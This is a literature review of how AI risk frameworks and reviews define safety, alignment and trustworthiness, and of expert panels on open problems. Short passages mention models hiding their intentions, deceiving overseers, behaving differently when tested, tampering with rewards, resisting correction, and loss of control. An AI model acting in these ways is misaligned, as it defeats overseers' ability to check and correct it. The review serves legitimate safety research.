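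Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and moved likely matches to the top. They stopped after 7,945 records, when further matches seemed unlikely. They checked 91 documents in full, kept 43, and added 31 from later recommendations. The March 2026 version covers these 74 documents, 93% of them published after 2020.

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risk categories and subcategories and organised them using best-fit framework synthesis, which involves sorting items into an existing taxonomy and revising its categories where items do not fit. They started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas. The finished scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Six domains correspond closely to the original areas, and the seventh covers AI system safety, failures and limitations. Slattery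 and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework influences how risks are viewed. If they had started with the five problems in Amodei and colleagues' agenda, safety would probably have taken up much more of the scheme.

The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. More than 75% address AI system safety. Only 7% (about five frameworks) address multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and 3% (about two) address the welfare and rights of AI systems.

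The gap between 75% and 3% is partly due to the categories' different sizes. AI system safety is a domain with six subdomains, and a framework presumably counts as covering it if it mentions any of them. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are two of those six, so a fair comparison would be with other single subdomains, such as lack of robustness.

The coding method may also make coverage look narrower than it is. Slattery and colleagues say that a risk can belong to several domains, but they assigned each risk to the single most relevant category. AI-generated disinformation, for example, concerns both misinformation and misuse, so a framework that describes it once is counted as covering only one of them.

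The 7% figure means that few of the general frameworks Slattery and colleagues collected include multi-agent risks, not that researchers ignore the topic. They excluded frameworks devoted to one category of risk, so a detailed taxonomy of multi-agent risks would not count. They also ran the main search in 2024 and relied on recommendations after that, so they may have missed some of the later work on agents.

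### Gaps and contradictions

Two frameworks can omit different topics and both be correct, because omitting a topic such as AI welfare does not imply that it is unimportant. Such frameworks can be combined without removing anything from either. Frameworks contradict each other when their claims cannot both be true, for example if one attributes a risk to a designer's mistake and another attributes the same risk to a decision by the AI system.

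Average coverage is a poor measure of either kind of difference. If two frameworks each cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, they could cover the same 8 or have none in common, so their Jaccard similarity could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If each covered 8 at random, they would share 8 × 8/24 subdomains on average, or about 2.7, for a similarity of roughly 0.2. Slattery and colleagues do not report how much pairs of frameworks overlap, but anyone could calculate it from their public data.

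The same data could help find contradictions between frameworks. A second classification, the Causal Taxonomy, records whether each framework attributes a risk to humans or AI, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The frameworks attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. They may be describing different risks, so this near-even split is not evidence of disagreement. Finding a real conflict would require comparing the causes that different frameworks give for the same risk.

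Partial coverage can cause harm even when a framework is accurate. A company that used an average framework as its only checklist would miss two-thirds of the subdomains. Slattery and colleagues argue that a combined list makes such oversights less likely. None of the 74 documents covers all 24 subdomains, so every framework would have gaps in a self-comparison table with the subdomains as columns.

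### The cost of keeping everyone's words

The Repository keeps its sources' wording as far as possible, so its entries use different vocabularies. It places 1,506 of the 1,725 entries in the 24 subdomains, an average of about 63 each, and many of these must describe the same risk in different words. Slattery and colleagues call the 1,725 risks distinct in one passage, but the number is better understood as a count of entries. Readers who want one agreed definition of each risk have to rely on the subdomain descriptions.

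Slattery and colleagues reply that they wanted to record what each framework presented without imposing their own interpretation. They acknowledge that the structure gives up some precision to be comprehensive. This is a reasonable choice for a database. Some frameworks use "privacy" for leaks of training data, while others use it for freedom from government surveillance. If the team had replaced both with a single term, readers could not check whether it had merged two different problems.

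Readers need the risks to be sorted reliably into the shared categories as well as quoted in their original wording, but the evidence that the sorting is reliable is limited. One reviewer coded each risk, with team discussion where relevant, and nobody outside the team has formally tested whether other people would make the same choices. Having two outside coders separately classify a few hundred entries would show how reliable the coding is.

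Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, make the more technical criticism that the Repository's taxonomy is available as a spreadsheet but not in a machine-readable format. They want a formal vocabulary in which each concept has defined links to others, so that programs built by different organisations can exchange information about risks.

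### Do later writers reuse existing categories?

Golpayegani and colleagues cite the Repository but use their own vocabulary, based on the EU's AI Act and international standards. They began developing it before the Act was final, and they needed terms that companies could use to document compliance. They then added it to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, an existing community resource, so they also built on shared terms, though not the Repository's.

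In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) cite the Repository's count of 74 documents as evidence of fragmentation. They say that regulators cannot easily compare audits and that practitioners keep reinventing definitions. They propose their own taxonomy, with 10 categories and 70 active subcategories.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, which audits AI systems, argue that naming a risk is much easier than turning it into a test. Their main example uses published results on whether GPT-4 would reveal email addresses that had appeared earlier in its input. It did so in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no examples of such disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. An auditor needs categories precise enough to specify these tests and decide how serious each result is.

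Galdon Clavell and colleagues also link their taxonomy to 18 other frameworks. For example, they mark their category for leaks of personal information as an exact match for the Repository's privacy subdomain. A new taxonomy with accurate links to earlier ones adds less confusion than one without them, but someone has to keep the links up to date. Their category for leaks already has a new name and a broader meaning, so the match may no longer be exact.

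Recent surveys show little sign of adopting the Repository's scheme. Wang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and both surveys of agents organise their material differently. The sample is small, and a list of harms may be less useful for surveys of technical research. Still, these cases suggest that survey writers won't necessarily use a shared classification just because one exists.

Later papers have reused some categories from individual overviews. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses Hendrycks and colleagues' four categories as approaches to making AI safe and reliable, though it discusses alignment separately from the other three. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the same four alongside Amodei and colleagues' earlier problems and explains that the newer scheme is broader. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)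 uses RICE and backward alignment to describe its contribution.

These examples show that an overview can give later writers a shared vocabulary, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the papers that ignored these categories or chose others. Counting the categories used in new papers before and after each overview would help estimate this, particularly if the count included papers that do not cite the overview.

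Such a count would also need to check how each paper defines its terms. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) borrows the distinction between forward and backward alignment from Ji and colleagues but notes that the original is often less strict. In the 2025 paper, backward alignment means changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment. Ji and colleagues use the term for testing and governance throughout a system's life, including before training. A safety test that leaves the model unchanged is therefore backward alignment under the original definition but not under the later one.

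## Studies of what "safety", "alignment" and "trustworthy" mean

Researchers changed the meaning of "backward alignment" within two years of the term's first appearance. They also disagree about what the field's main terms mean, partly because each can refer to two kinds of thing. "AI safety" can mean a field of research or a property of a system. "Alignment" can mean a state that a system reaches or a process that never ends. "Trustworthiness" can mean a property of a system or what its users believe about it.

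### Safety as the reduction of harm

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes a very broad definition of the field, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as well as terrorism and AI systems that act against human interests. It excludes work with other aims, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power over AI, or using AI to give people new forms of political representation.

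Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many researchers to accept this definition when asked, but find that these researchers often talk and act as if it were false. One tendency is to reserve "safety" for future catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, define ML safety research as work that makes ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The other is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and reduces them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object only to the idea that work must use these methods to count as AI safety.

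They judge each definition by whether it explains what unites the field's typical research and whether it helps to reduce harm. The definition focused on catastrophe explains the research poorly, because most technical safety research uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such material. The engineering definition excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent systems would have reasons to seek power, a central question in the field.

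To compare how definitions of AI safety affect harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first supports whatever work promises to reduce harm most. The second applies the same test only to work on future catastrophes, and the third only to engineering. Both restricted communities would pass over useful projects and leave useful experts out of policy discussions. A critic might reply that the broad definition takes attention away from catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would still come first if it reduced harm the most, but not automatically.

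The comparison favours the broad definition by design, since a community with more options can always match one with fewer if it chooses well. But choosing well is hard, because nobody can reliably say whether a study of biased hiring software will prevent more harm than a study of deceptive AI. Members of a specialised community may also be better at judging one another's work.

The definition also depends on researchers' aims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that, under the catastrophe definition, two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentions future systems would count as safety research. Their own definition has a milder form of this problem. A method for classifying blurry images counts if its inventor wants to prevent accidents, but not if the inventor only wants a better camera.

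### A broader picture from peer-reviewed work

A review of the field has to turn such a definition into a rule for including papers. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They narrowed the search with terms for the stages of a system's life, and closed it on 1 November 2023. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 after dropping papers that did not focus on AI, did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

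They sorted these papers by eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can lead a model to wrong answers. The next largest groups concerned a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model works, and systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included the papers on existential risk and proofs about systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. Most of the proposed methods were algorithms that the researchers had tested, and about 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs.

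Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They argue that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the arguments about existential risk to oppose safety measures in general. They still want researchers to study existential risk, but as one concern among many.

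The review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed safety work deals with practical problems in current systems. It can't show how much of the whole field does so, partly because a search for "robust" is bound to find papers on noisy data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites they call central to AI safety discussion in some communities. A search of only those sites would probably find far more about catastrophe.

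### The engineers' complaint

Engineers defined safety long before AI researchers began using the word. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. Khlaaf regards alignment with human values as a *system requirement*, the engineering term for a description of what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, including when it does exactly what its designers intended.

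Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. By the same reasoning, showing that a model follows its intended values does not show that it is safe.

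Khlaaf also separates *hazards*, which are conditions that can lead to harm, from *risks*, which combine a hazard's severity with its probability. A language model that writes biased text is a hazard. Assessing the risk means estimating how badly the text could hurt people and how often it will appear, which both depend on where people use the model. Many lists of AI "risks" give neither severity nor probability, so in Khlaaf's terms they list hazards at best.

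In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". One of their examples is the *safety case*, traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, when their purpose is to show that a system meets existing ones. Another example is *red-teaming*. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but AI developers use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful output.

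They worry mainly that familiar terms will lead officials to think an AI system has met military or industrial standards. That is a good reason to be careful with terms such as "safety case", which regulators use as a basis for approving systems. It is a weaker reason to adopt one engineering vocabulary throughout AI, because engineers don't fully share one. Khlaaf notes that different standards define "error", "fault" and "failure" differently.

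The meaning of "safety" varies as well. A US National Science Foundation workshop, reported in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), brought together researchers from robotics, control theory, software verification and machine learning. They found no single concise definition of safety. In programming languages, it can mean that a program never confuses one type of data with another. For aircraft it can mean avoiding collisions, and for generative AI it can mean not hallucinating.

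Khlaaf, like Harding and Kirk-Giannini, puts harm at the centre and rejects the idea that good intentions make a system safe. But Khlaaf defines a property that an assessor can check for a particular use, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field. A philosopher's paper on power-seeking AI can therefore belong to the field without helping anyone certify a system.

### Where safety ends and security begins

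Some of the definitions that Harding and Kirk-Giannini group together differ in how they treat deliberate misuse. Amodei and colleagues concentrated on accidents, while Wikipedia's definition includes misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes dividing the subject by intent, so that a safe system avoids causing unintended harm and a secure one withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

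They compare this to sending a message. Random noise or an attacker may alter it, and the two problems look alike to the recipient. To guard against noise, the sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message that lets the recipient detect accidental changes. A checksum won't stop an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new one, so guarding against attackers requires a code that depends on a secret key.

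Khlaaf instead divides the subject by the direction of harm, using "safety" for protecting the world from the system and "security" for protecting the system from the world. This division often gives the same classification as the previous one, but not always. Italics in the table mark inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Division by intent | Division by direction |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training | Safety | *Safety* |
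| A thief copies a company's model | Security | *Security* |
| Random noise corrupts the data a system receives | Safety | *Security* |
| A user tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code | Security | *Both* |
| A user openly asks for help with a crime, and the chatbot provides it | *Unclear* | *Safety* |

The last case fits poorly into the division by intent. The user intends the harm, so it is not an accident, but nobody has attacked the system. Much public concern about AI misuse involves cases like this. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* avoids the difficulty by counting malicious use as a safety problem. Participants in the workshop also counted resistance to attackers as one of three kinds of safety, along with keeping a system out of dangerous states and protecting the people who interact with it.

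A rule based on intent is still useful for choosing a defence, as the message example shows. It is less useful for dividing the literature, since a single failure can involve both security and safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff themselves describe an attacker who takes control of a car, which is a security breach, and crashes it, which is a safety failure.

### Alignment of what, with what?

According to *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), anyone who uses the word "aligned" for AI has to specify what should be aligned and what it should match. The paper describes three common pairs of answers.

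| Ideal | What should be aligned | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behaviour | Its developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in real use | An outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | What highly advanced AI tries to bring about | Outcomes that do not involve a takeover |

The definitions these studies quote differ. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that models are not aligned with their users if their output is "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user". Varshney wants developers to tune models to "the social norms and values of their user community". Ngo and colleagues ask for AI systems with goals "aligned with the goals of humans". A helpful and truthful chatbot could satisfy the first definition but fail the second by violating a community's norms. Its output might also reveal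 little about whether its goals meet the third.

The ideals can also conflict. People worried about misinformation want models to hallucinate less, but those worried about a takeover may see a danger in the same improvement, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could deceive its overseers more effectively. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do what its developers want and still make its users addicted or polarised. Training a model to show only acceptable reasoning may please users but also teach the model to hide its intentions.

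Another source of conflict is that developers test for good behaviour more easily than for the absence of bad behaviour. In logic the two goals are equivalent. Let D(a) mean that a system performs act a, and W(a) that its developers want it to. Then

D(a) → W(a)

says that the system does only what they want, and

¬W(a) → ¬D(a)

says that it does nothing they don't want. Each formula implies the other. But in practice developers check a short list of wanted tasks, and they can't list every unwanted act. Jha and colleagues point out that a model may improve on mathematical tests while hallucinating more, and cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than GPT-4.5.

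They conclude that no single ideal of alignment can unite the three, since one measure may advance one ideal and set back another. This is too strong. A doctor can have the single aim of keeping a patient healthy even though a drug that helps the heart may damage the kidneys. Reducing total harm from AI could likewise be a single aim. The examples do show that a developer can't tell from the word "alignment" alone which side of a trade-off to choose.

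Jha and colleagues also don't show how often the trade-offs occur. They accept that some measures could serve more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance while barely reducing task reliability. They propose measuring whether reducing hallucination makes models better at scheming, but they have not done so.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a related ambiguity in "misalignment". Some researchers use it for any departure from a chosen target, even a harmless one. Others also use it for harmful results. The recommender system is misaligned only in the second sense. The paper favours targets that developers fix in advance, because people can otherwise decide what a system was supposed to do after seeing what went wrong. If harmful results count, it is also unclear how many years of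 consequences to include. A fixed target makes alignment easier to judge, but a system that meets it can still do great harm, so somebody has to assess safety separately, as Khlaaf recommends.

### Reviews of value alignment

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) looked at a larger set of definitions in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They found 734 papers in Scopus, published up to November 2023, screened them down to 128, and added 44 from reference lists. One person then coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers, and the full text of 85.

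They report that researchers broadly agree on the general idea that AI should act in line with people and their values. The detailed definitions are "diverse and often shallow", and some papers have none. Some researchers mean that a machine and a person should pursue matching objective functions, which are formulas for what each is trying to maximise. Others state a general goal without saying how to reach it. One group bases its definition on which social norms people prefer.

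McKinlay and colleagues respond by defining value alignment as a continuing process in which people and machines express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings. The process has to respect the mental limits of both and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition captures a good deal of the literature, but it doesn't let a tester ask whether a model is aligned, as the usual definition does. The tester can ask only how well the process is going, and would first need some way to measure that.

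*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defines value alignment as a class of problems instead of a single challenge. The definition uses an idea from economics, in which a principal relies on an agent to act on the principal's behalf.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Researchers on trust have faced similar problems for longer. *Appropriate trust* means, roughly, trusting a system as much as it deserves. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) searched for work on it from 2012 to June 2022. Of the articles the review tried to retrieve, 75.3% did not define appropriate trust or any related concept. The review gives this figure as "75.3% (n = 312)". The 312 is probably the total, because 235 out of 312 rounds to 75.3%, and no total would make 312 articles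 round to that percentage.

They kept 65 articles, all of which defined the idea at least indirectly. Sixteen offered new definitions, often without relating them to earlier ones. The researchers also used "calibrated trust", "warranted trust" and "appropriate reliance", sometimes interchangeably.

The choice of definition can reverse a result. One of the articles measures appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which people follow a model when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues instead call trust appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. A user who knows this and follows every suggestion has appropriate trust by the second definition, but scores only 80% by the first. Another user thinks the model is right only half the time, but has the expertise to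 follow all of its correct suggestions and ignore the wrong ones. That user scores 100% by the first definition, but trusts the model too little by the second.

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the trustworthiness of AI systems rather than users' trust in them. They searched two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, for articles from 2018 to 2025 that mention "trustworthiness". They found 241, removed six extended abstracts, and kept 43 that helped explain the concept.

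The 43 articles approach trustworthiness through seven themes:

- transparency;
- audits and benchmarks;
- people's tendency to treat AI as human;
- fairness and other ethical concerns;
- effects on society, and regulation;
- reliable performance;
- existing definitions from standards bodies and earlier research on trust.

Mehrotra and colleagues see a tension between transparency and performance. Some researchers think people should trust a system because they can understand it, while others think people should trust it because it works, even if nobody can explain how.

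They also checked the articles for properties listed in an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 articles, accountability and explainability in 12 each, security in four, and safety and reliability in three each. In their survey, Chen and colleagues reserve "trustworthy" for systems that function reliably and securely, but reliability and security are among the rarest properties in the conference articles. The survey and the articles therefore use the same word for largely different qualities, though the difference would probably be smaller in a sample from technical conferences.

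Of the 43 articles, 34 did not explicitly describe any way to verify or validate trustworthiness. Some researchers gave people questionnaires or observed whether they followed a system's advice, which measures people's trust rather than whether the system deserves it. Mehrotra and colleagues call trustworthiness a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". For example, a company that equates trustworthiness with accuracy can call a system trustworthy even if people cannot challenge the system's decisions.

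### What reviews do with definitions

Writers who object that a term has too many definitions often propose a new one themselves. The table shows how four of the reviews dealt with the multiple definitions.

| Review | End of search | Treatment of definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues (2023) | June 2022 | A map of existing terms, then a new definition |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | November 2023 | Search terms and exclusion rules to mark out the field |
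| McKinlay and colleagues | November 2023 | An analysis of themes, then a new definition |
| Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) | September 2025 | Seven themes and a comparison with a published standard |

Chen and colleagues also wrote a new formal definition of a safe system for their survey. Mehrotra and colleagues' 2023 map relates their definition to about ten existing terms. McKinlay and colleagues compare their methods with earlier reviews in detail, but it is harder to translate an older definition of value alignment into theirs.

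Surveys may have helped to spread a common description of alignment, though Ji and colleagues were probably repeating a phrase that was already familiar. Their survey defines alignment almost exactly as LaCroix says people commonly describe value alignment, as making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. McKinlay and colleagues found broad agreement on the general idea in papers published mostly before that survey.

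The dates also make it hard to blame surveys for the confusion. Three of the four searches ended before or soon after Ji and colleagues posted their survey in October 2023, and before the surveys of language-model safety that followed. Most of the definitions the searches found were already in use by then. No later review has repeated the searches, so nobody knows whether definitions have since become more alike. The papers from 2026 describe the same problem using examples, without counting definitions.

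These reviews also provide little evidence about how surveys define terms. Both reviews of trust excluded survey papers. McKinlay and colleagues set out to include only papers that attempted a definition, so their review can't show what share of the literature lacks one.

### One definition or several

A shared definition has practical benefits. McKinlay and colleagues argue that without one, researchers can't easily assess the state of the field or see what to work on next. Mehrotra and colleagues warn in their 2023 review that loose terms confuse new graduate students in particular. Lin, Sun and Shroff think a clear distinction between safety and security would help funders and regulators direct money and rules to the right problem.

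The workshop participants found no single definition of safety, but they agreed that it depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. They therefore wanted better languages for specifying safety in each setting, along with shared benchmarks that contain many kinds of safety problem.

Jha and colleagues object to a single definition because a shared word can hide disagreement about values. Two researchers may both support "alignment" even though one wants AI to obey its developers and the other wants it to serve society even against its developers' wishes. But some of the hidden disagreement is about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority mostly do so because they think it is unlikely. A better definition would make that disagreement easier to see,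 but researchers would need evidence to settle it.

These positions lead to different advice about institutions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social harms and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams. Jha and colleagues want conferences to sort alignment papers into separate tracks with specialist reviewers, and they consider Roytburg and Miller's proposals for uniting safety and ethics research premature. A conference could follow both recommendations by accepting the whole range of work and assigning each paper to reviewers who know its subject. The advice is harder to reconcile for company teams, because a merged team still has to decide which harms to work on first.

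A field can have a broad name and still use narrow terms for its results. "Medicine" covers an enormous range of work without causing much confusion, because doctors diagnose particular diseases. Broad words cause more trouble when someone has to test a system against them. The EU's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent, but Jha and colleagues point out that its discussion of auditing does not distinguish between the different ideals. An auditor could reasonably test a model for demographic bias or for the ability to copy itself without human help, and these tests require quite different methods.

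## Expert panels and polls on open problems

A team writing a survey paper can describe what other researchers seem to agree on, but it doesn't usually ask them. Since the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments and research groups have convened panels to write down points of agreement, and others have polled researchers about them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. In all, 96 experts contributed, including writers and senior advisers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the project. The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 of the 30 countries, all but the United States.

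The panel advised the writers but did not have to approve the text, so the writers could describe a dispute without waiting for both sides to accept the wording.

The 2025 edition lists six questions on which, by "broad consensus among researchers", progress would help:

- how fast AI capabilities will advance, and how to measure this;
- which levels of risk should trigger protective measures;
- how policymakers can get information that matters for public safety;
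- how to assess the risks of AI reliably;
- how models work internally;
- how to design models that behave reliably.

Researchers can agree on such a list fairly easily, because wanting a question answered doesn't commit them to a particular answer. A researcher who expects AI to escape human control and one who thinks this is impossible could both accept all six questions.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe gaps in the evidence for each risk. For example, they report that few studies connect workers' actual use of AI to their pay and employment, especially outside the US. They also want more detailed accounts of how loss of control could happen, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

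Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the United Nations panel that this edition was meant to complement. The panel's preliminary report, issued in July 2026, also covers human rights, culture and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Both panels say that governments need evidence to act well but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

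### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight prepared a draft, and all participants could comment on it in writing and in person over several rounds. The aim was to set out points of broad consensus on technical research. The document sorts this research into three areas:

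- *risk assessment*, which measures how likely and how severe a harm is;
- *development*, which covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking the result;
- *control*, which covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when necessary.

The committee found that researchers use "non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes", so it provided a glossary for use only within the document, without claiming that its definitions were better than the alternatives. The glossary defines alignment, for instance, as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. These shared definitions allowed participants to agree on research priorities without settling what the terms should mean elsewhere.

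The boundaries between the areas also depend on definitions. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if the filter is part of the system, and to control if the system is only the language model behind it. (A caption in the document assigns the filter to different areas, apparently by mistake.)

A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The new edition repeats the glossary's definitions and its disclaimer, but adds a fourth area, *societal resilience*, which means preparing society for failures and misuse. This was a subsection of control in the 2025 edition, and it became a separate area because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

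They also named several priorities that had become more urgent:

- preventing misuse and limiting the damage from it, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery;
- making open-weight models safer, since anyone can download and modify them;
- finding tests and controls that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it;
- checking the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems.

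A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. According to the report, some of these principles rest on established practice, while others, especially those for groups of interacting agents, still need research.

### Agreeing on the problem but not its size

Researchers can agree that a problem deserves study but disagree about how serious it is or how to solve it. Three examples from the 2026 documents show different combinations of agreement and disagreement.

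| Problem | How serious is it? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Experts disagree widely | Methods are at an early stage |
| Effects on jobs | Economists disagree about the scale | Studies of retraining have mixed results |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Harm is well documented, but data on its frequency are limited | Methods are comparatively mature, but too few developers use them |

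Loss of control is the clearest case in which experts agree on a problem but dispute its size. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes three views of how likely it is within the next several years. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be extreme. The report also describes a broad consensus that AI systems at the time could not cause loss of control.

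A year later, Bengio and colleagues split the question into three. Loss of control would happen only if AI systems had the necessary capabilities, tended to use them harmfully, and were deployed where they could do damage. Experts disagree about all three conditions. The split is some progress, because two researchers can now find out whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how companies will use it. But experts also disagree about which capabilities would be enough, so they could look at the same test results and still disagree about the danger.

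More evidence may not settle this disagreement soon. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines how well existing tests measure the properties that could lead to loss of control. It finds that the evidence shows "weak plausibility", and attributes this to immature evaluation methods rather than low risk. Both sceptics and those who are worried can therefore cite its findings.

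Experts may disagree partly because they have different ideas of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a poll of AI experts, found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Respondents who had never heard of terms such as "scalable oversight" were notably less concerned, and more likely to see AI as a tool. If unfamiliarity caused the lack of concern, a good introductory survey paper could reduce disagreement. But people who are worried about AI are more likely to read about its risks, and the poll can't separate the two explanations.

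### Scoring priorities for AI security

Panels that negotiate a text rarely show how strongly each member supports each item. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) used scores instead. The agenda covers how to protect AI systems from theft and attack, how AI is used in cyberattacks and defence, and how to contain AI agents that might behave maliciously. Staff at Irregular, an AI security company, and the research institute RAND led the project.

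The researchers interviewed five of the 30 experts they invited and drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants suggested more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates to leave 68. Each participant privately rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5 before discussing them. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts to do the same work.

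Gekker and colleagues converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and averaged them. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that everyone working on a project contributes equally, so a new effort that joins three others gets a quarter of the credit.

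| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | A hub for AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Standards for expert red-teaming |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects models while they run | A framework for managing risks from agents |
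| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Analysis of how AI could attack the computers it runs on |

The two lists differ so much because a website of useful documents is much easier to create than a national deterrence strategy. The top-ranked hub has an importance score of 8.75, compared with 46.89 for the deterrence strategy.

Gekker and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Irregular, whose staff helped design the method, sells red-teaming and security assessments, and both services scored highly for cost-effectiveness. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias in the method and recommendations.

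### Why shared terms came ninth

A standard taxonomy of AI security terms came ninth in the published list of cost-effective projects. It was tenth by raw score but moved up one place because the list leaves out security audits, which came second but already appear among the most important projects.

The taxonomy's importance score was 15.20, less than half that of any of the ten most important projects. This gap is partly a result of the conversion, which makes a 5 worth ten times as much as a 4. The published averages and standard deviations imply that ten experts rated the taxonomy. One gave it a 5, five a 4, two a 3 and two a 2, for an average of 3.5. The same calculation for the deterrence strategy gives an average of 4.0 from nine experts. A half-point difference on the original scale therefore became a threefold difference in the published scores.

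These experts apparently wanted clearer terms, but few thought them essential. The taxonomy made the list because it seemed useful relative to the effort it would take. With only ten ratings, its exact rank means little, and experts in other areas of AI safety might score it differently.

The formula may also overstate the value of another taxonomy, because in it every new effort adds at least a small share. This is reasonable for security tools, but a second glossary that contradicts the first could make it harder for people to understand one another.

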